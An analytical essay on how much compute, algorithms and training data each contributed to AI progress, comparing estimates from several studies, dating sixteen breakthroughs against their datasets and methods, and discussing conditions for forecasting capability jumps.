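Outsiders can't examine a private model to find out which input improved it, but they can estimate how much compute, algorithms and data each contributed by training older and newer kinds of model or comparing the published results of many models. Four studies have attempted this, one on image recognition and three on language models. Their estimates of data's contribution differ a good deal, mostly because some of the studies varied the data very little.

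### Measuring a compute-efficiency gain

Gains are usually measured in compute saved. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It knows how the 2025 method improves with compute, and estimates that this method would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model.

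> compute-efficiency gain = compute the old method would need ÷ compute the new method used = 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

The 2026 model is therefore as good as a model trained with the old method in a run ten times the size of the 2025 one. A factor of 3 came from the larger run, and a factor of 3.3 came from everything else.

Researchers have long called the second factor "algorithmic progress", but the 2026 model also learned from newer text, and better text reduces the compute needed, just as a better network does. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, now thinks the name is probably a misnomer and prefers "software progress". Analysts can calculate a model's compute from its size and the number of training tokens, but they have no comparable measure of the tokens' quality, so they count the effect of quality in the remainder.

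### Estimates from past models

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI studied about a hundred ImageNet models in 2022. They fitted a statistical model, based on scaling laws, of how compute, algorithms and the amount of data affect accuracy. They then divided the credit among these three factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added.

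Suppose more compute alone adds 4 points to a score, a better algorithm alone adds 2, and the two together add 10. Compute contributes 4 points if it is added first and 8 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average, 6, and the algorithm's is the remaining 4.

Erdil and Besiroglu attributed about 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. They estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 25 months.

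The 10% estimate covers only the number of images, which could explain little of the change after 2012 because most vision researchers kept training on the same 1.2 million. The period also starts after ImageNet came out, so the estimate leaves out the move from small collections to large ones, which made a very large difference in the Caltech and PASCAL experiments.

The result also depends on the performance target. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI reimplemented 15 vision models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because an old network can reach it with a bit more compute. With a hard target, an old network might need an almost unlimited amount, so algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. The choice of target can change the estimated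 pace of algorithmic progress about tenfold.

The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who used models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance fell about threefold a year, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 64. Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives about sixfold a year, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025, including post-training.

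These numbers are fragile. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extending that pace over a year would give a 244-million-fold gain in compute efficiency (5¹²), which is implausible.

Ho acknowledges that the 2024 estimate assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Ho's team also tried to determine whether the gains came from using data better or from using the model's size better. Better use of data appeared to contribute more, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed this result.

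A larger sample of models wouldn't fully solve this problem. Developers usually change the network, the training procedure and the text at the same time, so historical records mix their effects, and separating them takes experiments.

### Two changes that pay off at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 that they cite from Ho's work. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the measured savings should have reduced compute by a factor of 21.7 relative to the LSTM, the network design that transformers replaced, but combining the changes reduced it by a factor of only 7.9.

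The group then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy loss target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Most other improvements saved roughly the same share of compute at every size. The correction to the scaling laws that DeepMind published with Chinchilla is another exception, but Gundlach and colleagues calculated its benefit instead of testing it.

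They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Compute-efficiency gain | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a log scale because the gains multiply. Two changes account for 88% of the total, and both would have looked much less impressive in a small experiment.

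Ho notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure of 352 depends on the trend continuing over a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. LSTMs might also do better at large sizes if researchers spent years tuning them, as they have with transformers.

The study provides little evidence about data. Gundlach and colleagues did not compare training corpora, and they measured success by loss, which is hard to compare between models trained on different text. A model trained on textbooks might predict forum posts badly and still do better on an exam. A factor of about 6.5 between their total and Ho's 22,000 remains unexplained, and they list better data as one possible explanation, along with better ways of splitting text into tokens and errors in their own extrapolation.

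### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that forecasters should count data as a third input, alongside algorithms and computing power, because it explains much of what they call algorithmic progress. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba. Its network and training setup are practically the same as those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of maths, code and multiple-choice questions that other models had written to cover the skills people test.

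Ho finds much of this persuasive. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and at Ho's preferred rate of tenfold a year, software should have improved a million-fold between them. Their networks don't look different enough to explain that. But training on a stronger model's output can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's BERT, kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% of its training compute, though the 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT itself. Ho still isn't sure that such copying explains enough of the progress, because some studies that tried to exclude copies also found very fast improvement.

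Part of the gain may come from training on data that is closer to the benchmarks. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child drilled for one test since birth, and expects that Llama 2 would still beat it on obscure forum posts from 2008, which benchmarks don't cover.

Millidge also proposed training old and new networks on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see whether the change in networks or the change in data matters more.

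### Seven recipes and seven corpora

An experiment published in September 2026 came close to this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public training recipe (the network design and training settings) and one public text corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, the imitation of OpenAI's Reddit-based collection, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection of web pages.

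They trained models from scratch with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations, and adjusted the balance between model size and amount of text for each combination. Because they couldn't compare losses across different corpora, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They then calculated how much less compute a newer corpus or recipe needed to match the score of the 2019 one.

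| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Compute-efficiency gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

The first two gains are for training with 10¹⁹ operations. A model trained on the 2025 text matched the 2019 result with about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Better text saved more than three times as much compute as better recipes did, which supports Millidge.

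To test whether certain recipes needed certain corpora, the researchers also ran all 49 combinations at a middle budget. An additive formula with one term for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variation in scores, so better recipes and better text generally helped regardless of what they were paired with. However, the last row of the table shows that the two gains should not be multiplied. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 predicts a 44-fold saving in compute, but the 2025 recipe and text together needed only about fifteen times less compute than the 2019 pair. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar shortfall when they combined their changes.

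### What a small experiment can miss

The biggest runs in this experiment used about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's training compute, and small models probably benefit more from careful filtering because junk text takes up more of their limited capacity. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text did better than filtered text once models reached 330 million parameters. The gain from text could therefore shrink at the scale of commercial models, but it need not disappear. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of corpora at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, which claimed a tenfold gain for one new corpus. Most older web corpora in that comparison were within a factor of three of each other.

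How good a dataset looks also depends on the benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 mixture of books, code and scientific papers, did much worse on general multiple-choice questions than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the Pile's legal opinions and patents don't help much with such questions. On a coding or law benchmark, the Pile might have looked like an improvement.

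The strongest objection comes from the researchers themselves, who think better model recipes were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible at all. Training across thousands of chips can fail because the updates to the weights become unstable or the memory runs out, and many of the well-known improvements since 2019 prevent such failures. These failures don't occur in runs of 10¹⁹ operations, so the benefit of preventing them doesn't appear at that size. Other improvements, such as FlashAttention, a faster way of doing the transformer's central calculation, save time without reducing the number of operations, so a measure based on operation counts doesn't capture them.

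One reply to Millidge describes a similar effect in ordinary training. Modern improvements saved a factor of about three on a three-million-parameter transformer, but volunteers who applied nearly the same improvements to a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 saved a factor of about ten.

The experiment may also understate the value of data. Nearly all its corpora are selections from the same web crawl, and it did not test expert-written text, synthetic text or reinforcement learning environments, on which laboratories now spend heavily. A coauthor of Gundlach's paper, replying in the discussion of Millidge's argument, doubts that one unit can measure such different things. An improvement that lowers loss and one that teaches a model to follow instructions both help, but there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

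Data was clearly the larger factor for small models on easy questions. The experiment gives much weaker evidence about how much data contributes to the performance of the largest models, where the objections about scale are most serious.

### The case for compute

Some researchers think it is a mistake to emphasize either data or algorithms. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods with built-in human knowledge tend to help for a few years and then lose to general methods that can use more computing power. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, computing power can even produce data, as it did when AlphaGo Zero generated its own training games.

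Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) adds that an idea can succeed because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if other ideas are just as good. AlexNet suggests that neural networks could not succeed until cheap graphics cards were available. Counting the algorithms that succeeded therefore partly measures which ones suited the hardware.

Gundlach's results give this view some numerical support. If a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute, then spending more on training produces apparent algorithmic progress even without new algorithms. Training budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger transformers of the same modern type would appear to gain 63% in efficiency every year when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary transformers. At 10¹⁶ operations,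 where the scale effect is small, they estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress brought perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold they assume for hardware.

Davidson thinks the distortion is modest if a company measures progress over short periods. In the example with invented numbers, the company measured a 3.3-fold gain by using the 2026 method on a 2026-sized run. To remove the effect of extra compute, it can run the new method at the 2025 size and estimate how much compute the old method would need to match the result. In the example, the old method would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain, so most of the improvement remains. Over a decade, the two measurements would probably differ much more because compute has grown so much.

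Recent evidence also suggests that larger training runs don't explain all the gains in capability. Ho observes that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated on December 4, 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. If "algorithmic progress" has its usual meaning, it includes better data, so the statement is evidence against larger runs as the main cause but doesn't separate the effect of data from that of algorithms.

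Compute has another use, which is running experiments. McCandlish still calls it an important foundation for AI research and development. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress depends on both research labour and research compute:

> software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In a formula with assumed exponents, doubling research compute alone raises progress by about 37%, and doubling both compute and research labor doubles it. The evaluation group METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this purchase brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli says this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula. The same reasoning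 applies to a better dataset or algorithm, because researchers had to try many versions to find it, and the number they could try depended on their compute.

### Why averages can't date a jump

All four studies measure what an input contributed over several years, not what caused a jump in a particular month. Suppose better text cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 every year for six years, while better algorithms contribute nothing for five years and then a factor of 4 in the sixth. Over the six years, text contributes a factor of 11.4 and algorithms only 4, so a study of averages would correctly find that text contributed more. But the total gain is a factor of 1.5 in each of the first five years and 6 in the sixth, and the jump in the sixth year is due to the algorithms.

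Conversely, a dataset could determine when a jump happened even if it contributed little to progress over the following decade. This would happen if a laboratory could not train its networks properly until somebody collected enough labelled examples. ImageNet's effect on the PASCAL detection scores may be an example.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers doesn't fully fit either pattern. Gundlach and colleagues describe algorithmic progress as punctuated, with rare large changes separated by long periods of small ones. But they estimate that the transformer brought a gain of a factor of 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels, so the gain from one invention grew as developers used more compute. A laboratory that built a very large transformer in 2020 could have seen a jump three years after the invention, at a time that depended on its budget.

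None of the four studies covers the best-documented recent jump, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that their early gain on tests such as MATH was equivalent to roughly ten times more compute. That equals about two years of progress at the standard estimate of threefold a year, or one year at the tenfold rate that Ho considers most likely.

Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. This average rate doesn't identify the cause, which could be better text, a new algorithm, much larger runs or some combination. Telling these apart would require training with the older recipe on the newer text and with the newer recipe on the older text, using the same compute. Only OpenAI has everything needed to do this.

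## How often a release came shortly before a jump

If datasets usually set the date of a jump, jumps should come soon after a new dataset and long after the algorithm they use. Two essays argue from dates that this is what happened. The better known is Alexander Wissner-Gross's on Edge, which takes six famous advances and counts back from each one to its main algorithm and its main dataset:

| Advance | Algorithm, years earlier | Dataset, years earlier |
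|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 | Spoken Wall Street Journal articles and other texts, 3 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 |
| Google translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources, 1 |
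| GoogLeNet, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 | ImageNet, 4 |
| Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 |

The algorithm lags add up to 109 years and the dataset lags to 16, so the averages are 18.2 and 2.7 years. Wissner-Gross's arithmetic is right, but the problem is his choice of dates.

The first row does not belong in the table. Wissner-Gross describes the 1994 result as human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, but a year later machines were still far behind people, even on sentences read aloud.

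Wissner-Gross also dates algorithms from their first proposal but often dates datasets from their latest version. Watson's documents count as one year old because IBM had updated them the year before, but they included Wikipedia, which opened in 2001. Programmers could run Atari games on ordinary computers from 1996. Using 2001 and 1996 instead raises the average dataset lag from 2.7 years to 7. The opposite correction is to date algorithms by their newest part. Deep Blue's rebuilt scoring formula was at most a year old, GoogLeNet's design was new, and the Atari program used a training method from 2013. The average algorithm lag in these three cases is then at most one year, compared with four years for the datasets.

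A copy of Wikipedia or the web is always about as old as the project that uses it, so it will look recent whatever caused the jump. Frequent releases also make the latest dataset look recent. If a field gets a new dataset at regular intervals, a jump unrelated to datasets will come, on average, half an interval after the latest one. Chance would therefore produce an average lag of 2.7 years in a field that gets a new dataset every five years or so. Vision researchers got new datasets more often than that. PASCAL began in 2005, Tiny Images came out in 2008 and ImageNet in 2009, so a jump in any year from 2005 to 2012 would have come within about three years of a release.

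The table also omits hardware. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems and found that it doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Even at the slower rate, compute grows more than a thousandfold in 18 years. An algorithm that needed a thousand times more compute than its inventors had would have taken about that long to become practical, whatever datasets came out in the meantime.

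### Four breakthroughs in language models

AI researcher Jack Morris makes a similar argument about language models in *There are no new ideas in AI* (Freethink, 2025), a reprinted newsletter post. Morris ties each of four breakthroughs to a source of data that researchers had not used at scale before. Deep networks learned from ImageNet, transformers from web text, chatbots from human ratings, and reasoning models from "verifiers", programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer. Morris points out that the methods are old. Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s led to the training objective for text prediction, and the type of reinforcement learning that language models use dates to 1992.

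Morris writes that each breakthrough "unlocked" a source of data, which weakens the case that new data triggered the jumps. ImageNet was three years old when AlexNet used it. Common Crawl had been public for six years when Google introduced the transformer, and compilers are decades older than reasoning models. Only the human ratings were new. If a method made data usable years after it became available, the method determined when the jump happened.

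Morris guesses that without these inventions, researchers would have found another network for ImageNet and another way to learn from web text. The evidence is that one group spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network, a state-space model, until it performed about as well as a BERT-style transformer trained on the same data. This is good evidence that the data limits how far a model can get, whichever network engineers choose, but weaker evidence about timing, because the group already had the transformer's result to aim for. In Gundlach's experiments the older LSTM needed up to 29 times as much compute as a transformer, so without the transformer the same jump would probably have come later or needed more compute.

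All four of Morris's cases are successes, and the list leaves out games, where AlphaGo Zero generated its own data. *Data-Driven Breakthroughs and Future Directions in AI Infrastructure* (2025), a review of the field, likewise concludes that access to data was the main catalyst of AI breakthroughs. But it also describes algorithms, data and compute as having "evolved in tandem", and if they did, we can't tell from the order of events which one led.

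### Sixteen cases under one rule

Anyone who wants a fairer count has to fix the rules before looking at the lags. In the count below, an advance qualifies on three conditions:

- It beat the best earlier results on its task by a wide margin, beat leading human players, or put an ability into general use for the first time. This leaves out the 2001 face detector, which was faster but no more accurate.
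- The dates of the system and its main data are public. This leaves out Claude Mythos Preview and the commercial coding models.
- Each task appears once, under its best-known system.

Data counts from the year researchers could first get it, not from its last update. The method is the newest general technique the system relied on, and its lag is zero if the system's builders invented it. The compute column shows growth between the data and the jump, calculated from the doubling times that Sevilla and colleagues found, so it describes a typical system of the period, not the one in the row.

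In the last column, "trigger" means the release determined when the jump happened. "Needed" means the system depended on data that had already been available for years. "Not decisive" means the system could have succeeded without that release. A question mark means the verdict is doubtful.

| Advance | Newest data or environment | Data lag, years | Newest method and its lag, years | Growth in typical compute | Verdict |
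|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Grandmaster games | 6 | NegaScout, 14 | 10× | Not decisive |
| Google translation, 2005 | Web and news text | 0 | Statistical translation, 17 | 1× | Trigger? |
| Watson, 2011 | Wikipedia | 10 | Mixture of experts, 20 | 150× | Needed |
| Deep networks for telephone speech, 2011 | Switchboard | 18 | Hinton's way of setting initial weights, 5 | 7,000× | Needed |
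| AlexNet, 2012 | ImageNet | 3 | Dropout, 0 | 55× | Needed? |
| R-CNN object detection, 2013 | ImageNet | 4 | AlexNet, 1 | 260× | Needed? |
| DQN on Atari, 2013 | Arcade Learning Environment | 1.4 | AlexNet, 1.2 | 7× | Not decisive? |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Records of human games | over 10 | Deep convolutional networks, 3 | over 10,000× | Not decisive |
| Neural networks on SQuAD, 2016 | SQuAD | 0.3 | Existing designs | 2× | Trigger |
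| AlphaStar, 2018 | StarCraft II interface and recordings | 1.3 | League training, 0 | 6× | Trigger? |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | Dota 2 | 6 | PPO, 2 | 3,000× | Needed |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Common Crawl | 9 | Transformer, 3 | 150,000× | Needed |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Protein Data Bank | 49 | Its own network design, 0 | over a trillion | Needed |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Contractors' answers and rankings | 0 | PPO, 4 | 1× | Trigger |
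| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | LAION's image-text pairs | 0.4 | Diffusion on compressed pictures, 0.7 | 2× | Trigger? |
| o1, 2024 | MATH and GSM8K | 3 | Not published | 60× | Needed? |

The release triggered the jump in five of the sixteen cases. In eight cases the system needed data that had long been available, and in the other three the release was not decisive.

The compute column shows that typical training compute grew at least tenfold, and usually far more, in every case with a data lag of three years or more. Some systems, though, used far more or far less compute than was typical. Epoch AI estimates that DQN's training took 2.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, less than a hundredth of AlexNet's and only about three times what a Stanford group had used for a network in 2009, so a shortage of compute probably didn't delay the Atari result. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, by contrast, used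 about 4,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, when the trend predicted a hundredfold increase. Its 2017 successors, including the one that learned without human games, used more than ten times as much as any earlier model, according to Epoch AI.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 has the longest data lag in the table and is one of the few cases where researchers later reduced the training data and measured the effect. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had wanted for decades to predict the shape from the chain. They publish the shapes they find by experiment in the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971. In the CASP contest, held since 1994, teams predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. DeepMind's first AlphaFold had the best results in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 did far better in 2020.

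DeepMind did not release the code for training AlphaFold 2. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the system, matched its accuracy, and then retrained it on random samples of the data. They scored it from 0 to 1 by how closely the distances within a predicted shape matched those found by experiment.

| System | Protein chains used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First AlphaFold, 2018 | over 100,000 | 0.62 |
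| OpenFold | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| OpenFold | 10,000 | over 0.81 |
| OpenFold | about 132,000 | 0.83 |

The new design did slightly better than the old one with less than a hundredth of the data. The two systems were tested on different proteins, so the comparison is rough, but growth in the database between 2018 and 2020 can't explain a jump of this size. Compute doesn't seem to have been scarce either. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, about two months on a single chip. The new network is the best candidate for the trigger.

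That does not mean somebody could have built AlphaFold 2 in the 1990s, when the database was much smaller. A random sample of 1,000 chains from today's database is more varied than the first 1,000 chains that biologists worked out. When Ahdritz and colleagues restricted variety instead of number, training on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the known fold types gave worse results than training on 5,000 chains chosen at random. The program also compares each protein with the sequences of its relatives in other species. Biologists collected most of those sequences after the 1990s, and the experiment did not reduce their number.

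### Moving the doubtful cases

Seven of the sixteen verdicts are doubtful, so five is only a middle estimate of the number of triggers. Three of the five are in doubt because Google also had more computers and a leading designer in 2005, AlphaStar needed a new training method, and OpenAI had a private image generator before LAION released its data. Without those three, only SQuAD and InstructGPT remain, or one case in eight.

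The other four could move the opposite way, from not triggered to triggered. AlexNet and R-CNN would count as triggered by ImageNet if it takes three or four years to learn to use a dataset of that size. DQN would count if the shared interface mattered, rather than the old emulator underneath it. OpenAI never published o1's training problems, which may have included a large new collection. If all four moved, the total would be nine of sixteen, so the true share of triggered jumps could be anywhere from an eighth to a little over half.

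These verdicts have less effect on the comparison of lags. The median data lag is 3.5 years, and the median method lag is 2.5 years in the 14 cases where it is known. The method was newer than the data in nine cases, and the data was newer in six. Wissner-Gross's large gap between algorithms and datasets disappears when the same dating rule is used for both.

The gain that followed SQuAD was limited to one narrow task, and InstructGPT's data mainly made existing abilities easier to use. None of the advances with the widest consequences, such as AlexNet, GPT-3 and the reasoning models, is a clear case of a new dataset determining when the advance happened.

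### Releases that no jump followed

Wissner-Gross, Morris and the sixteen cases all start from successes. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) starts instead from 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language, with results taken from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded scores. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates, and the others had hardly any history in which a jump could appear. The site is incomplete, and a small check by the same group suggested that it held about a third of all record results, so some benchmarks that look abandoned may only be missing scores.

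Ott and colleagues could trace a longer history for just 654 benchmarks, and they sorted the score curves by shape. Of 1,079 curves, 460 rose steadily, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed flat for a while and then rose sharply. The last shape is the closest to a jump, but in those cases the benchmark was already available throughout the flat stretch, so its release can't have determined when the rise came. The researchers scaled each curve to its own range, so a sharp rise on the graph can be a small gain in the actual score.

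Researchers' attention is even more uneven than these figures suggest. Koch and colleagues found 4,384 datasets on the same website in 2021, and datasets from twelve institutions made up more than half of all uses. Researchers often borrow an old dataset instead of using one made for their task. For example, only about 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their programs on a dataset built for it. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) counted 24,065 datasets in March 2023 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and found that 82 of them accounted for 80% of the downloads.

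These numbers give a rough upper limit on the share of datasets that lead to a jump. If each of the sixteen advances had come from a different dataset among the 4,384 on Papers With Code, the share would be less than one in 270. Counting only the five triggers, it would be about one in 900. The true rate is surely higher for datasets as ambitious as ImageNet, and the sixteen cases leave out smaller jumps, but a new release by itself is a very poor sign that a jump is coming.

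Better promotion may help a dataset get used. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets from 2018 with 20 unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own public rankings of results, while none of the unpopular ones did. Competitions made no clear difference, as two of the popular datasets and three of the unpopular ones were part of one. The samples are tiny, but the ImageNet contest may have been an exception in drawing so many researchers to one dataset.

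Erdil and Sevilla studied the jumps instead of the datasets. They estimated that at most one record improvement in fifty is ten times the size of recent ones. That is at most about 31 of the 1,552 improvements they studied across 435 benchmarks, or one for every fourteen benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also judges such jumps unlikely but possible, and calls the evidence "highly limited". Even the arrival of reasoning models is a borderline case. Epoch AI had defined an acceleration as at least a doubling in the pace of progress, and it estimated a 1.95-fold increase for 2024.

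Erdil and Sevilla's model also helps explain why a release can look like a trigger when it isn't one. In their data, improvements on a benchmark shrink roughly as follows:

> size of the nth improvement ≈ size of the first ÷ √n

The fourth improvement is therefore typically half as large as the first, and the ninth a third as large. The largest gains come soon after a benchmark appears, when researchers apply methods that already work elsewhere. This may explain part of the quick rise on SQuAD, because the score of Stanford's first program understated what the methods of 2016 could do.

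### Datasets that people build when the methods are ready

The history of benchmarks fits the idea that people build datasets once the methods look ready. In the records Ott and colleagues studied, the number of active benchmarks began to rise in 2013, the year after AlexNet. By 2020 the new language benchmarks mostly tested inference and reasoning, probably because models were getting better at these, the group thinks.

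For four of the five triggers, an organisation that already had a promising method ordered or paid for the data. Google collected its own text, DeepMind helped to build the StarCraft II interface, OpenAI hired the contractors whose answers trained InstructGPT, and Stability AI funded both LAION and Stable Diffusion. The data may still have arrived last, which is enough to make it the trigger, but its date reflects when the organisation decided to go ahead. The fifth, SQuAD, came from a group that was mainly supplying other researchers. Another large reading dataset, NewsQA, came out the same year, so without SQuAD the jump might have come only a few months later.

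ImageNet is the clearest exception. Understanding AI reports that it got little attention for the first couple of years after its release. Meanwhile, neural networks were advancing independently of it. Sevilla and colleagues note that researchers were training convolutional networks on graphics chips by 2006, and that by 2009 one group had used them to train a network with 100 million weights, more than AlexNet had. Speech laboratories adopted deep networks between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition.

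A short lag between a dataset's release and a jump is partly a sign that the people who built the dataset already had a method for using it. Datasets such as ImageNet, Common Crawl and the Protein Data Bank came before such methods, and it took years for anyone to make full use of them. Datasets that organisations ordered for a project led to results within months. The systems needed the data in both cases, despite the different lags.

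Recent jumps are harder to check. *DMLR* (2023), a survey of research on data in machine learning, notes that advances in algorithms in the 2010s usually built on open datasets such as ImageNet and CIFAR, but that developers now keep the data behind their best models private. A count that requires public dates therefore leaves out most of the newest jumps. If private data led to those jumps, an organisation probably had it made for that purpose, and the lag between the data and the jump would again be short.

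## Anticipating the next jump

Researchers publish datasets far more often than jumps occur, so a forecaster who treated every release as a warning would nearly always be wrong. It is more useful to look for several conditions at once, and the record suggests four:

- A method that works on similar tasks exists, and some developer can afford the compute to apply it to this one.
- A program can score the task.
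- Current models succeed at it some of the time.
- A new source of examples or rewards is on its way.

### Tasks that a program can score

Some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei argues that this difference largely decides what AI learns next. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows real quality, and the score ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. Most benchmarks lack the last property, but averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a graded score.

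Preparation can make a task easier to verify. Reading code for mistakes is slow, but once a programmer has written good tests, a computer can check any number of attempts. Other tasks remain hard to verify. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a new diet is healthy takes years. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives a similar list of conditions in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. He says a model can practise a task well if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and get a reward.

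Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to score and that models have gone on to solve most of them. But researchers prefer benchmarks that are easy to score, so there are few hard-to-score ones for comparison. The law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", which makes it hard to refute, and it doesn't predict when they will be solved. Programs could score both the MATH problems and Montezuma's Revenge for years before models did well on them, which is why the list also includes partial success.

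### One hit and one miss

Here is how the four conditions would have looked before o1 and before a year of slow progress on a robustness test. The test uses tiny CIFAR-10 photographs with small changes that a program picked to fool the network.

| Condition | Competition maths, summer 2024 | Altered photographs, August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Method and compute | PPO and GRPO, and models as strong as GPT-4o | Training on altered pictures, cheap |
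| Automatic score | Yes | Yes |
| Partial success | About 12% on the AIME | About two thirds of pictures |
| New examples or rewards | None that outsiders knew of | Computer-generated pictures |
| What followed | o1 solved 74% | Slower progress than forecasters expected |

Competition maths meets three of the conditions, and outsiders can't judge the fourth. This counts as a successful but vague prediction. Minerva was already solving half the MATH problems in 2022, so a forecaster would have found the same three conditions met two years too early.

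The photographs meet all four conditions, but no jump followed. Perhaps few companies had a reason to spend much on the problem. If so, the list needs a fifth condition, that somebody wants the ability enough to pay for it. Neither case is a fair test of the conditions, because they come from a record that includes o1.

### How forecasts have fared

Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley had helped to create MATH and MMLU, and in August 2021 Steinhardt paid for a contest to forecast the best scores on these and two other benchmarks. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results as of June 30, 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, but the best results were 50.3% and 68%, both far into the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress in recognising actions in video was also somewhat faster than forecast,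 while progress in recognising altered photographs was slower.

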